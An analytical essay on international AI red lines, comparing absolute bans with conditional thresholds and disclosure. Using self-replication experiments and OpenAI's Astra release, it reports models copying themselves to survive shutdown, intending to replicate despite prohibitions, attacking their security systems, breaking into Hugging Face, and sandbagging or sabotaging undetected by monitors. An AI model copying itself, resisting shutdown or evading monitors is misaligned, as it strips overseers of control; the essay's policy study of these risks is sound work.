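The wording that IDAIS agreed in Beijing leaves unclear whether a system crosses the red line by copying itself on a researcher's order. Under that wording, no system should "be able to" copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance." The reference to ability makes a laboratory test relevant, but the reference to approval seems to exclude a test in which a researcher orders the copy, because the order is itself explicit approval. Approval is not part of the machinery, however, so a program that can copy itself after an order could go through the same steps without one, though this does not show whether it ever would.

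### Copying on command

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A language model only produces text, so the team connected each one to a program that carries out the commands the model writes and reports the results back to it. Each model was told to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device." A trial succeeded if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine out of ten trials and Llama in five out of ten, and neither model refused in any trial.

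In three of the failed trials, Llama overlooked that a copy needs its own language model, and it sometimes started a dummy program instead. In another, a system shut down its own model after identifying a possible conflict between two programs.

The team chose downloadable models because a commercial one, such as OpenAI's o1, runs on its developer's servers, so a copy of the surrounding software would stop working once OpenAI switched those servers off. Both models were also weaker than o1 and Google's Gemini, which OpenAI and Google had recently rated at the lowest level of replication risk.

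In March 2025 the team extended the test to 32 models, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Eleven of them copied themselves at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded in seven. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Success correlated with general ability (0.69), and no model below a certain score on a general benchmark succeeded. The second Fudan paper estimates that models may have had the ability since June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting. If the ability comes with general competence, a developer would find it hard to remove without making the model worse at other things.

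The set-up made the task much easier than an escape. The copies moved between two containers, sealed compartments that behave like separate computers, on one physical server. The instruction included the target's login details, the target had a suitable chip, and nobody was watching for intruders. The team defined replication as copying to a device that the system already "has access to", which leaves out breaking in, paying for computing and staying unnoticed. In the first study, the team began with two machines on a local network but ran the repeated trials on a single isolated machine for safety.

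On a literal reading of the Beijing clause, the Fudan systems copied themselves with human approval and assistance, although the researchers say that no human intervened. Someone ordered the copy, which is certainly approval, and supplied a password and an empty machine, which is arguably assistance.

Ten trials also give only a rough success rate, since nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. But one success is enough to show that a system has the ability. If the line forbids being able to copy on command, some AI systems had crossed it by the end of 2024, and better experiments are unlikely to change that conclusion. The finding is modest, because computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence. A self-copying AI system is more worrying than a virus because of what each copy can do once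 it is running. The Fudan trials did not test this, as they ended when the copy answered a greeting.

### Copying that nobody ordered

The Fudan team also tried a scenario in which nobody mentioned copying. It gave the larger Qwen2.5 model a file announcing that the current system would be permanently shut down and replaced, and asked it to keep the system running through the upgrade. The model put a full copy of itself on another server. This was one way to follow the instruction to "maintain the system's persistent operation", though the team treats it as a case of an AI system's goals diverging from human ones. The team describes a single successful trial with one model, so the result doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

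*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test report, studied the same question on a larger scale. It tested 21 model variants, each running as a service on a cluster, a group of machines that share work. Each had to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting down its running instances. The instruction did not mention copies.

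Eighteen of the 21 models launched at least one extra instance in some of their runs. An extra instance did little good if it belonged to the service being cut back. Only seven models ever set up an independent service that would outlast the cuts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 percent of its runs. Qwen2.5, which had copied itself nine times out of ten in the Fudan team's tests, launched extra instances in 80 percent of its runs here but never an independent one. Other models launched too many instances. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among those that launched the most, but it set up an independent service in only a fifth of its runs.

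These results are hard to interpret as a breach. Ordinary cloud software routinely starts extra instances of a busy service, and engineers want it to. The researchers also count the independent service both as completing the task and as evidence of risk, so a model that carries out its instructions well looks more dangerous than one that fails. A "copy" of Claude in this test cannot have been a copy of the model, because its parameters stay with Anthropic. It was presumably a second copy of the software that calls the model, and the Fudan team had ruled out counting that as true replication. The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

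It is unclear what counts as "explicit" approval. An administrator who lets an AI agent manage a cluster has given it general permission, but probably has not explicitly approved each new instance. If every copy must be specifically ordered, routine maintenance may cross the red line, but if general permission is enough, almost nothing an agent does on its operator's machines would cross it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute had not yet seen evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This need not contradict the results of the two Chinese experiments. Researchers in both gave the model a goal that copying would serve, and AISI may reasonably hold that a model pursuing such a goal is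 not acting spontaneously.

### Survival on real networks

AISI's own test, RepliBench, breaks an escape into parts. A system would have to obtain its own model file and computing power, install itself there and stay there. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

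A model can score well on each step of an escape and still be unlikely to complete all of them. If an escape needed four steps and each worked 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 13 percent of the time. In practice the steps vary in difficulty, and models did best at getting money and computing power and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. The test tasks were also simplified, and a real escape would have to remain undetected throughout. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

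In May 2026 Palisade Research, a Berkeley group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, required its systems to break into the target machine before copying anything to it, a step the Fudan team had left out. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that a large Qwen model produced a working copy of itself in 19 percent of attempts and a smaller, newer one in 33 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, but it was installing Qwen rather than copying itself, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's model file. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year, which is fast progress at hacking and installing software.

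In one run, the smaller Qwen model started from a single prompt and spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team stopped the run after three stages, while the last copy was still working. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade's own paper, also reports a version in which each new copy had to launch the next step itself. This version succeeded in three of 48 runs, a rate that Palisade calls close to that of the first step in its standard versions. The published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

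Palisade had planted security flaws in all the target machines, and real networks often have monitoring that these lacked. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an expert who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters fills about 54 gigabytes, and a well-run company might notice a file that large entering or leaving its network. A copy also needs a powerful chip, which most computers don't have.

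Whether copies could survive depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it, so even accurate success rates would not settle the question. Suppose 33% of attempts produce a working copy, and defenders remove each copy after it has made four attempts. Each copy then leaves 1.32 successors on average, and 100 copies grow to about 1,600 after ten rounds. If defenders remove each copy after two attempts, it leaves 0.66 successors on average, and the 100 shrink to one or two over the same period. Palisade measured how often an attempt succeeds against weak targets, but nobody has measured how quickly defenders would find the copies.

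No published experiment shows an AI system copying itself across actively defended networks and persisting there. The Global Call's organisers defended their deadline with a forecast about this kind of spread. AI agents did attack real organisations in 2026, but an agent can break into a company without leaving a working copy of itself behind. If the red line forbids only self-replication across defended networks, nobody has shown that any system has crossed it.

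### Against the operators' wishes

People who worry about losing control of AI care most about copies that the operators did not want, but the evidence for these is the thinnest. In 2024, the Fudan team showed a system copying itself just before a shutdown, but only after someone had added code that ordered it to do so when the shutdown signal arrived. In 2025, a model arranged for its program to restart automatically, but the team had told it to prevent anyone from stopping the program.

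The closest thing to disobedience comes from an earlier Shanghai experiment that Liu and colleagues summarise. Models had to keep a busy service running, and in some versions the researchers prohibited replication. When the researchers added the threat of a shutdown, some models again showed an intention to replicate despite the prohibition. This matters because the operators' wishes were clear. But the workplace was simulated, copying was the obvious solution to the assigned problem, and a model that ignores one of two conflicting instructions may just have ranked them badly.

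The operator's approval is also a poor safeguard when the operator is a criminal. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI getting out of control than about cybercriminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques. A gang that releases a self-copying AI system has explicitly approved every copy. The Global Call's line, which forbids copying without human authorisation, would permit this unless "authorisation" means permission from the owners of the machines. The Beijing line would forbid it only because the system copies itself without further human assistance. The gang would still be breaking ordinary laws against hacking, so the gap matters less for punishing anyone than for defining what the lines are meant to prohibit.

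### When a system improves itself

The same sentence in the Beijing statement forbids unapproved self-improvement, which, unlike replication, leaves no copies to count. Read literally, the ban would cover some very small changes. Liu and colleagues let AI agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps each agent's core instructions in a file the agent can edit. Some agents rewrote those files in response to what they had read. The researchers then gave the file that one model, MiniMax-M2.1, had edited to several models and tested each with 30 attempts to trick it. With the edited file, MiniMax fell for none instead of one, which could easily be chance. A smaller Qwen model fell for ten instead of sixteen.

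An AI agent changed and perhaps improved itself without anyone approving the edits, and it apparently became more resistant to manipulation. Hardly anyone would say this crossed a red line. The Beijing signatories were surely thinking of something larger, since they mention "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", but they did not say how large an improvement has to be to cross the line.

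AI companies now measure the larger kind of improvement in their own laboratories. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work. *When AI builds itself* (2026) had already reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

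These are companies' claims about their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of code a model writes is an especially weak measure of research, because writing code is only part of the job. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases prove little, but they fit a distinction reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Fifteen of the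 researchers interviewed distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and most expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

Even if the companies' figures are accurate, none of the reported work breaches the clause, because people approve it and take part in it. How much further a company could go without a breach depends on the wording. Under the readings in the table, the Beijing wording requires both approval and assistance, while the Global Call's requires only authorisation.

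| How a company develops the next model | Beijing line | Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code, and people plan, review and train | Within | Within |
| AI leads a quarter of the research under supervision | Within | Within |
| AI does 99 percent of the work, and people do the rest | Within | Within |
| A manager approves the project, and AI does all the work | Breach | Within |
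| AI does all the work, and nobody approves it | Breach | Breach |

A development project that takes people 100 weeks would take 74 weeks if AI did 26 percent of the work and one week if it did 99 percent, assuming for simplicity that AI's work takes no time. Even at 99 percent, the company would remain within both lines because people would still do the last 1 percent. The clause therefore permits nearly all of the acceleration that makes self-improvement frightening. Real projects would speed up less, since training and experiments take computing time however capable the researcher is. In eleven of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants mentioned computing as a possible limit.

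The approval could also become a formality. Someone could approve a design that no one has time to read and still satisfy the wording. Participants in The Future Society's London session raised the same problem about soldiers who approve a machine's choice of target. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." The assistance requirement would work against that pressure, but it is easier to drop than the approval requirement. Field and colleagues quote the Beijing line without the words "be able to" and "and assistance". That shortened version would allow a fully automated successor as long as someone had approved it.

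The table describes what companies do, but the Beijing line concerns what a system is able to do, so a system that could do the work without people would cross it even if the company kept them involved. Anthropic's 26 percent shows how the company currently divides up its work, but it doesn't settle whether Claude is such a system. Finding out whether Claude could build a better successor alone would require letting it try. If it succeeded, the test would itself be an instance of what the line forbids, except that the tester would have approved it.

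Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the researchers were divided over red lines for it, even though the interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if crossed, which is closer to a threshold than to a prohibition. One pointed out that a program that makes other programs run faster already improves AI in some small way. A researcher at a leading company thought that any limit set now might be crossed and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Another, who had left such a company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That description fits the nuclear taboo fairly well, but even a crude rule requires people to be able to recognize a violation.

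The sample was small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Still, the division is informative, because several interviewees expected the change to be gradual. If AI leads 26 percent of the research one month and 31 percent a few months later, it may be impossible to say in which month the line was crossed. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for internal use, in which case outsiders might learn of the change only afterwards.

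### After somebody says the line has been crossed

If a government used a nuclear weapon in war, people would know the taboo had been broken without having to read a paper's methods section. Leaders would meet within hours, and people would agree that something terrible had begun even if they disagreed about who was to blame.

The Fudan announcement had no such effect. The team called for international cooperation to control replication, but the two models stayed in circulation, and both appear again in the Shanghai laboratory's 2026 report. Nobody could have carried out the immediate shutdown that the first IDAIS meeting had recommended, because developers around the world had already downloaded the models. Nine months after the announcement, the Global Call still listed replication among the lines that governments should draw. The title of the Fudan team's first paper declared the line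 surpassed, but the team softened its language in the second, writing that systems had the ability to replicate and that the findings gave the world "a crucial time buffer".

Palisade's results led to a somewhat livelier argument, with much the same outcome. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned in remarks reprinted by Futurism that the world was "rapidly approaching" a point where no one could shut down a rogue AI. Other experts urged calm. Both sides assume that the event that matters has not happened yet.

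A line that forbids an ability can therefore be crossed in the laboratory without anyone treating the world as changed. Nuclear tests are a closer parallel than Hiroshima. Governments have tested many nuclear weapons since 1945, and nobody counts these tests as breaches of the taboo, because it forbids use in war. Similarly, a system that copies itself between two containers at a researcher's request has been tested, not used. Under the Beijing line, the test itself is a breach, which may be why so few people reacted as if one had occurred.

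But other governments did revise their plans after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, without waiting for it to be used on a city. A bomb that works in a desert will almost certainly work in a war, so they learned nearly everything they needed to know from the test. People learned much less from the Fudan trials, because a model that can copy itself with a supplied password may fail on a guarded network. Experiments come closer to real conditions as they remove these advantages one at a time, and Palisade removed the password about a year after the second Fudan paper. The calm of 2024 therefore doesn't show that laboratory results can be ignored.

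The hydrogen-bomb tests of 1954 also changed opinion by putting radioactive fallout into people's food. No replication experiment has harmed anyone, so the public has had nothing comparable to fear. Schelling's warning about breaking a line when hardly anything is at stake also applies here. The Fudan team wanted to strengthen the line on replication, but its announcement that the line had been crossed without harm may have led some readers to think that crossing it is safe.

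A crossing of this red line that mattered might at first look much like one that didn't. Millions of developers use open models like Qwen, and a copy that had escaped onto a rented server would look much like one that a customer had installed. Someone would have to discover that no person had started it, and then that other copies were still running after it was switched off.

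## Absolute prohibitions compared with thresholds and disclosure

When a developer finds that its model is close to a dangerous ability, a red line requires it to stop, a threshold requires it to add safeguards before continuing, and a disclosure rule requires it only to publish what it has found. AI companies already work with thresholds and disclosure, so anyone who wants governments to go further has to explain what an absolute rule would add.

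### The case for an absolute rule

The Global Call's organisers explain why red lines should be international and why they are urgent. They say less about why the lines should hold however good the safeguards are. An argument for that needs something like these four premises:

1. Competition moves AI developers forward in small steps, each of which is defensible by itself.
2. A line between two kinds of thing is easier to hold than a point on a scale.
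3. Governments can draw the line before irreversible harm occurs.
4. Whatever lies beyond the line is worth giving up.

If all of these are true, a rule that allows exceptions for good reasons will probably keep gaining exceptions until something terrible happens, so governments should prefer a rule that allows none.

There is good evidence that competition pushes developers forward. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that "Holding a model back is expensive", because AI companies have to show investors growing revenue to raise another $20 billion every year. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example of a defensible step. *Safety overview* (2026) mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and finds it better behaved in nearly every respect. In the hacking tests described in *Path to Astra* (2026), people tried to trick each model into giving forbidden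 help, and they succeeded in 8.5 percent of attempts with Astra, compared with 41 percent with Sol. But Astra is also much better at hacking. If each success with Astra did more than about five times as much harm as a success with Sol, the same number of attempts would do more harm in total with Astra.

Small risks also add up. Suppose each new model carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, which its developer can defend by pointing to the model's benefits. After twenty such models, the chance of at least one disaster is about 33 percent.

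Critics can object that engineers learn from small steps. Each release exposes flaws while the damage is still limited, and a developer can stop if the flaws look serious. If the lessons from each model halved the risk of the next, the total risk over twenty models would stay below 4 percent. Defenders of the premise can reply that new models also bring new abilities, which may add risk faster than experience removes it. Neither side has the figures to settle this, and the answer may differ between hacking, where failures are frequent and instructive, and engineered pandemics, where the first failure could do enormous harm.

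Schelling's focal-point argument supports drawing red lines by kind rather than degree, and OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how slow it can be to apply a threshold. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It decided on 1 September that Astra had. Twenty-six days is reasonable for a difficult measurement inside one company, but rival governments watching each other for a breach would want to know much sooner.

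Most dangerous AI skills increase gradually, so a line that marks a difference in kind has to be drawn around something else. Advocates can answer that some proposed lines, such as the one on nuclear launch authority, do mark a difference in kind, and that governments should start with those. This answer preserves the premise but narrows the argument, leaving out self-improvement, which most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed considered among the most severe risks.

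The nuclear taboo is weak evidence that governments can set a red line before harm occurs, because it formed after two cities had been destroyed. The UN Declaration on Human Cloning is a better example, since the General Assembly adopted it in 2005, when nobody was known to have cloned a person. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Global Call, gives a reason for acting early: "With AI, we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), focuses most on dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

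But acting early requires knowing what to forbid. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, sixteen months after the first version, it stopped tracking persuasion and moved autonomous replication to a list of topics for further research. The Global Call's organisers, by contrast, later added persuasion to their examples. At least one of them has probably misjudged the danger. Advocates reply that an unnecessary ban is the lesser mistake, because governments can repeal it but cannot undo a catastrophe. This argument applies better to a law than to a taboo, which nobody has the power to repeal. Schelling's story of the nuclear-dug canals suggests that people may go on avoiding an act without asking what they lose by it.

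The hardest premise to defend in general is that what a red line forbids is worth giving up. OpenAI argues that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. In one test, Astra discovered two unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. A ban on the skill would have left those flaws for somebody else to discover. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, by contrast, sacrifices very little. A ban on self-improvement would sacrifice the most, because a system that could do research by itself might also speed up medicine and safety research.

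An advocate might sensibly propose giving up such systems only until humanity understands them, but a ban that people plan to lift when conditions improve is a threshold with a demanding condition, not an absolute rule. The argument for absolute prohibition is therefore sound for a few uses of AI that are distinct and can be forbidden with little loss, and much weaker for the abilities its supporters fear most.

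### How conditional thresholds work

Sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, accepted the conditional approach at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. A UK government press release adds that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

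These thresholds apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company may build a model with any ability, however dangerous, as long as it can keep that risk low enough. The commitment not to develop a model at all, which resembles a red line, takes effect only after every safeguard has failed. The companies were to set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and publish them before a summit in France in early 2025.

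OpenAI's framework turns such a promise into a procedure. Its April 2025 version tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it makes existing routes to such harm considerably more dangerous, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented new route.

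Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it and gives the results to its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders. If the group finds that the model has reached the High or Critical threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

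OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is unusually specific. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it enables a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Regulators could measure the second condition more easily than anything in the Beijing statement's clause on self-improvement. But the measurement would come late, and OpenAI itself calls it a lagging indicator. After four months at that pace, the company would already have made twenty months of progress at the 2024 rate.

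Other proposed red lines have no such threshold. OpenAI has committed to begin tracking autonomous replication if the danger matures. No level of deception requires development to stop, though the safeguards for a High or Critical model must withstand any tendency testers find in the model to undermine them. OpenAI handles persuasion under separate usage policies. So even if company thresholds were as strict as red lines, this framework would cover only part of the Beijing list.

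The word "sufficiently" also leaves much to OpenAI's judgement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearer than the first but objected that its passages on safeguards generally did not specify how confident the company had to be. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, since the framework sets out who must decide and on what evidence. But the absolutist's worry about small steps applies to safeguards too, because a company under pressure can always judge slightly weaker ones sufficient.

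### GPT-6 Astra and the rule to halt

The Global Call's organisers believe that company frameworks have started to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice. As evidence, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level of cybersecurity. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. No OpenAI model had reached Critical when the campaign began, so nobody knew how the company would apply the rule, which was first tested with Astra.

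The April 2025 framework was still in use, and OpenAI (2026) had described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares the framework's text with what the company did.

| What the framework provided for | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | It was still revising the framework on 18 August and judged Astra by the existing definition on 1 September |
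| A halt in development until OpenAI had specified standards for Critical models | From 7 August it paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, and let other work on Astra continue |
| Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development | It added isolation, encryption and monitoring, and held back a large training run until 28 August |
| Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | It judged them sufficient on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, initially reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers |

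OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, but the rule may never have required it to. The rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August the company had concluded only that it could not rule this out. The framework requires extra safeguards, rather than a halt, for a model that is forecast to reach Critical. The halt also ends once OpenAI has specified suitable standards, and the company could argue that its new security controls were those standards. When it formally placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.

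Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. That description fits what happened better than it fits the word "halt". OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but partly because agents in one of its tests had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

The clearest departure from the text is that OpenAI was rewriting the framework when its models were already approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had expected, though not promised, to update the framework before any model became Critical. The order mattered because the point of writing standards in advance is to avoid writing them with a finished model waiting for release.

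The threshold still changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard problem. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own results from simulations, but they suggest that the extra work helped.

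One safeguard, however, had become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and the company found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what that reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI published these findings and released the model because it judged that the safeguards as a whole reduced the risk enough. That judgement may have been right, but outsiders cannot check it against the framework, which gives no figure for how often a monitor may fail.

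Under the Beijing statement, OpenAI probably could not have developed Astra at all. The statement forbids any system from having the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and OpenAI's definition of Critical comes close to that ability. The Global Call's example on cyberattacks forbids only the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, and OpenAI controlled the release. The organisers' claim is therefore fair if a red line means something like their cyberattack example, which works much like a threshold, but not if it means a prohibition "under any circumstances", which is how they define the term.

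### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The organisers also cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The campaign's page still named the policy as an example in July.

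Even the earlier pledge was a threshold, because development could resume once the safeguards were ready. The change added a condition based on rivals' progress, which Anthropic does not control. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops, less careful ones may build the same dangerous systems a few months later.

But if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, because only one company can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race, none would have to pause. The rule would stop working when competition was fiercest, which is the situation the absolutist's first premise describes.

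OpenAI's framework has a milder version of this condition. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last requirement prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful competitor, though its safeguards could still be only slightly better.

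Anthropic's new policy centres on roadmaps for safety work and published risk reports, which moves the company some way from thresholds towards disclosure. Anthropic was free to make this change because it writes its own policy. A government can also repeal its laws or leave a treaty, but it usually has to do so in public and against the objections of other parties.

According to the Global Call's organisers, Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the company refused to lift either restriction. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits.

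Anthropic kept a flat prohibition and abandoned a conditional one, but the difference may not be due only to the form of the rules. After the refusal, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. A long pause in development, however, might have lost Anthropic its place among the leading companies, so it may have had more at stake in that decision. The employees' letter is perhaps better evidence for absolute rules. Outsiders could understand at once what Anthropic was refusing to do and ask their own employers for the same, which would be harder with a clause about adequate safeguards and significant leads.

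### What AI researchers thought of red lines

The people who would have to work under such rules disagree about them. In interviews lasting 40 to 60 minutes, Field and colleagues asked 25 people about red lines for automated AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The team found some through publications and workshops, and ten through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

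The interviewees were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties, which fall into three groups in the study. One of these, the specification problem, is that a precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger that prompted it, while a vague limit is impossible to measure.

Some participants also worried about verification. A researcher at a leading company expected it to be "a nightmare to get people to verify" that they were following the rules. Some thought that enforcement would need authoritarian control or an unjustifiable degree of surveillance. This objection is serious for self-improvement, which a company can pursue on computers it already owns, but weaker for an act that leaves evidence outside the company.

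The remaining difficulty was timing. One former company researcher said that setting a line too early could hold back beneficial work, while setting it too late would make it useless when people needed it. Timing is a bigger problem for absolute prohibitions than for thresholds, because regulators can adjust a threshold's safeguards as they learn, but a prohibition they keep adjusting soon stops being absolute.

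Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid limits, often saying so unprompted. One, who worked at a non-profit, said, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". The most common suggestions were compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, more outside knowledge of the systems they use internally, and meaningful human oversight.

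A government can require disclosure today without deciding where the danger begins, and the reports may later help it choose a limit. Somebody still has to check that a company has reported everything. OpenAI's framework promises public results for major deployments but allows the company to shorten or redact them. Many interviewees expected the most capable research systems to stay inside companies, where a duty to report that began at release would miss them.

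Disclosing a danger also does not stop anyone from creating it. On the day OpenAI released Astra, it told the public that the model had become harder to monitor. Readers could avoid the product or press for regulation, but they could not delay the release. Disclosure is most useful when someone with the authority to act on a report is expecting it.

The study is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Most people invited did not take part, and those with strong views on self-improvement may have been more likely to accept. One author developed the themes alone, and nobody checked whether another reader would find the same ones. The team used Anthropic's Claude to help classify participants' positions on several questions, including red lines. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures. This is consistent with only five preferring them to red lines,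 since a person can want both.

Because of how the interviewers had defined a red line, participants were also mostly judging something like a threshold. A final, optional question mentioned a treaty that would stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. The interviews took place a year before Astra's release and did not ask about red lines on weapons or surveillance. They show that informed people see real obstacles to a red line on self-improvement, but provide little evidence about red lines that are easier to draw.

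### Just short of the line

An absolute rule may make everything it permits look acceptable. The nuclear taboo may have had this effect on conventional bombing. In the survey about an imaginary war with Iran, more Americans preferred an air strike that killed 100,000 civilians when the weapons were conventional than when they were nuclear. They might have felt the same in a world without the taboo, so this is only suggestive. If an AI company were forbidden to sell a system that persuades better than any human expert, it would be tempted to sell one that equals the best expert and advertise it as compliant.

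Governments could deal with this by placing early-warning thresholds below the line, as the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice, so that a developer could not claim that staying short of the line was enough. OpenAI's High level already serves as an early warning for its Critical level. Adding thresholds gives up some of the simplicity that made an absolute rule attractive, but only for permitted activities, where people have to weigh risks and benefits anyway. The objection is therefore a reason to supplement a red line rather than to go without one.

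The opposite worry is that a line drawn too early will stigmatise useful work. The cloning declaration, for example, called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain, which allowed scientists to clone embryos for medical research, voted against it because other countries could read the wording as condemning that research along with the cloning of babies. An early ban on AI systems that can break into computers could likewise bring suspicion on the security researchers who use such systems to find and fix flaws.

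Thresholds also obstruct legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might mistakenly interrupt tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. But OpenAI plans to keep adjusting the safeguards, and can correct a faulty one within days. No single person or organization can correct a stigma, so researchers may avoid a subject because funders and colleagues disapprove, even after the original reason for the disapproval has gone.

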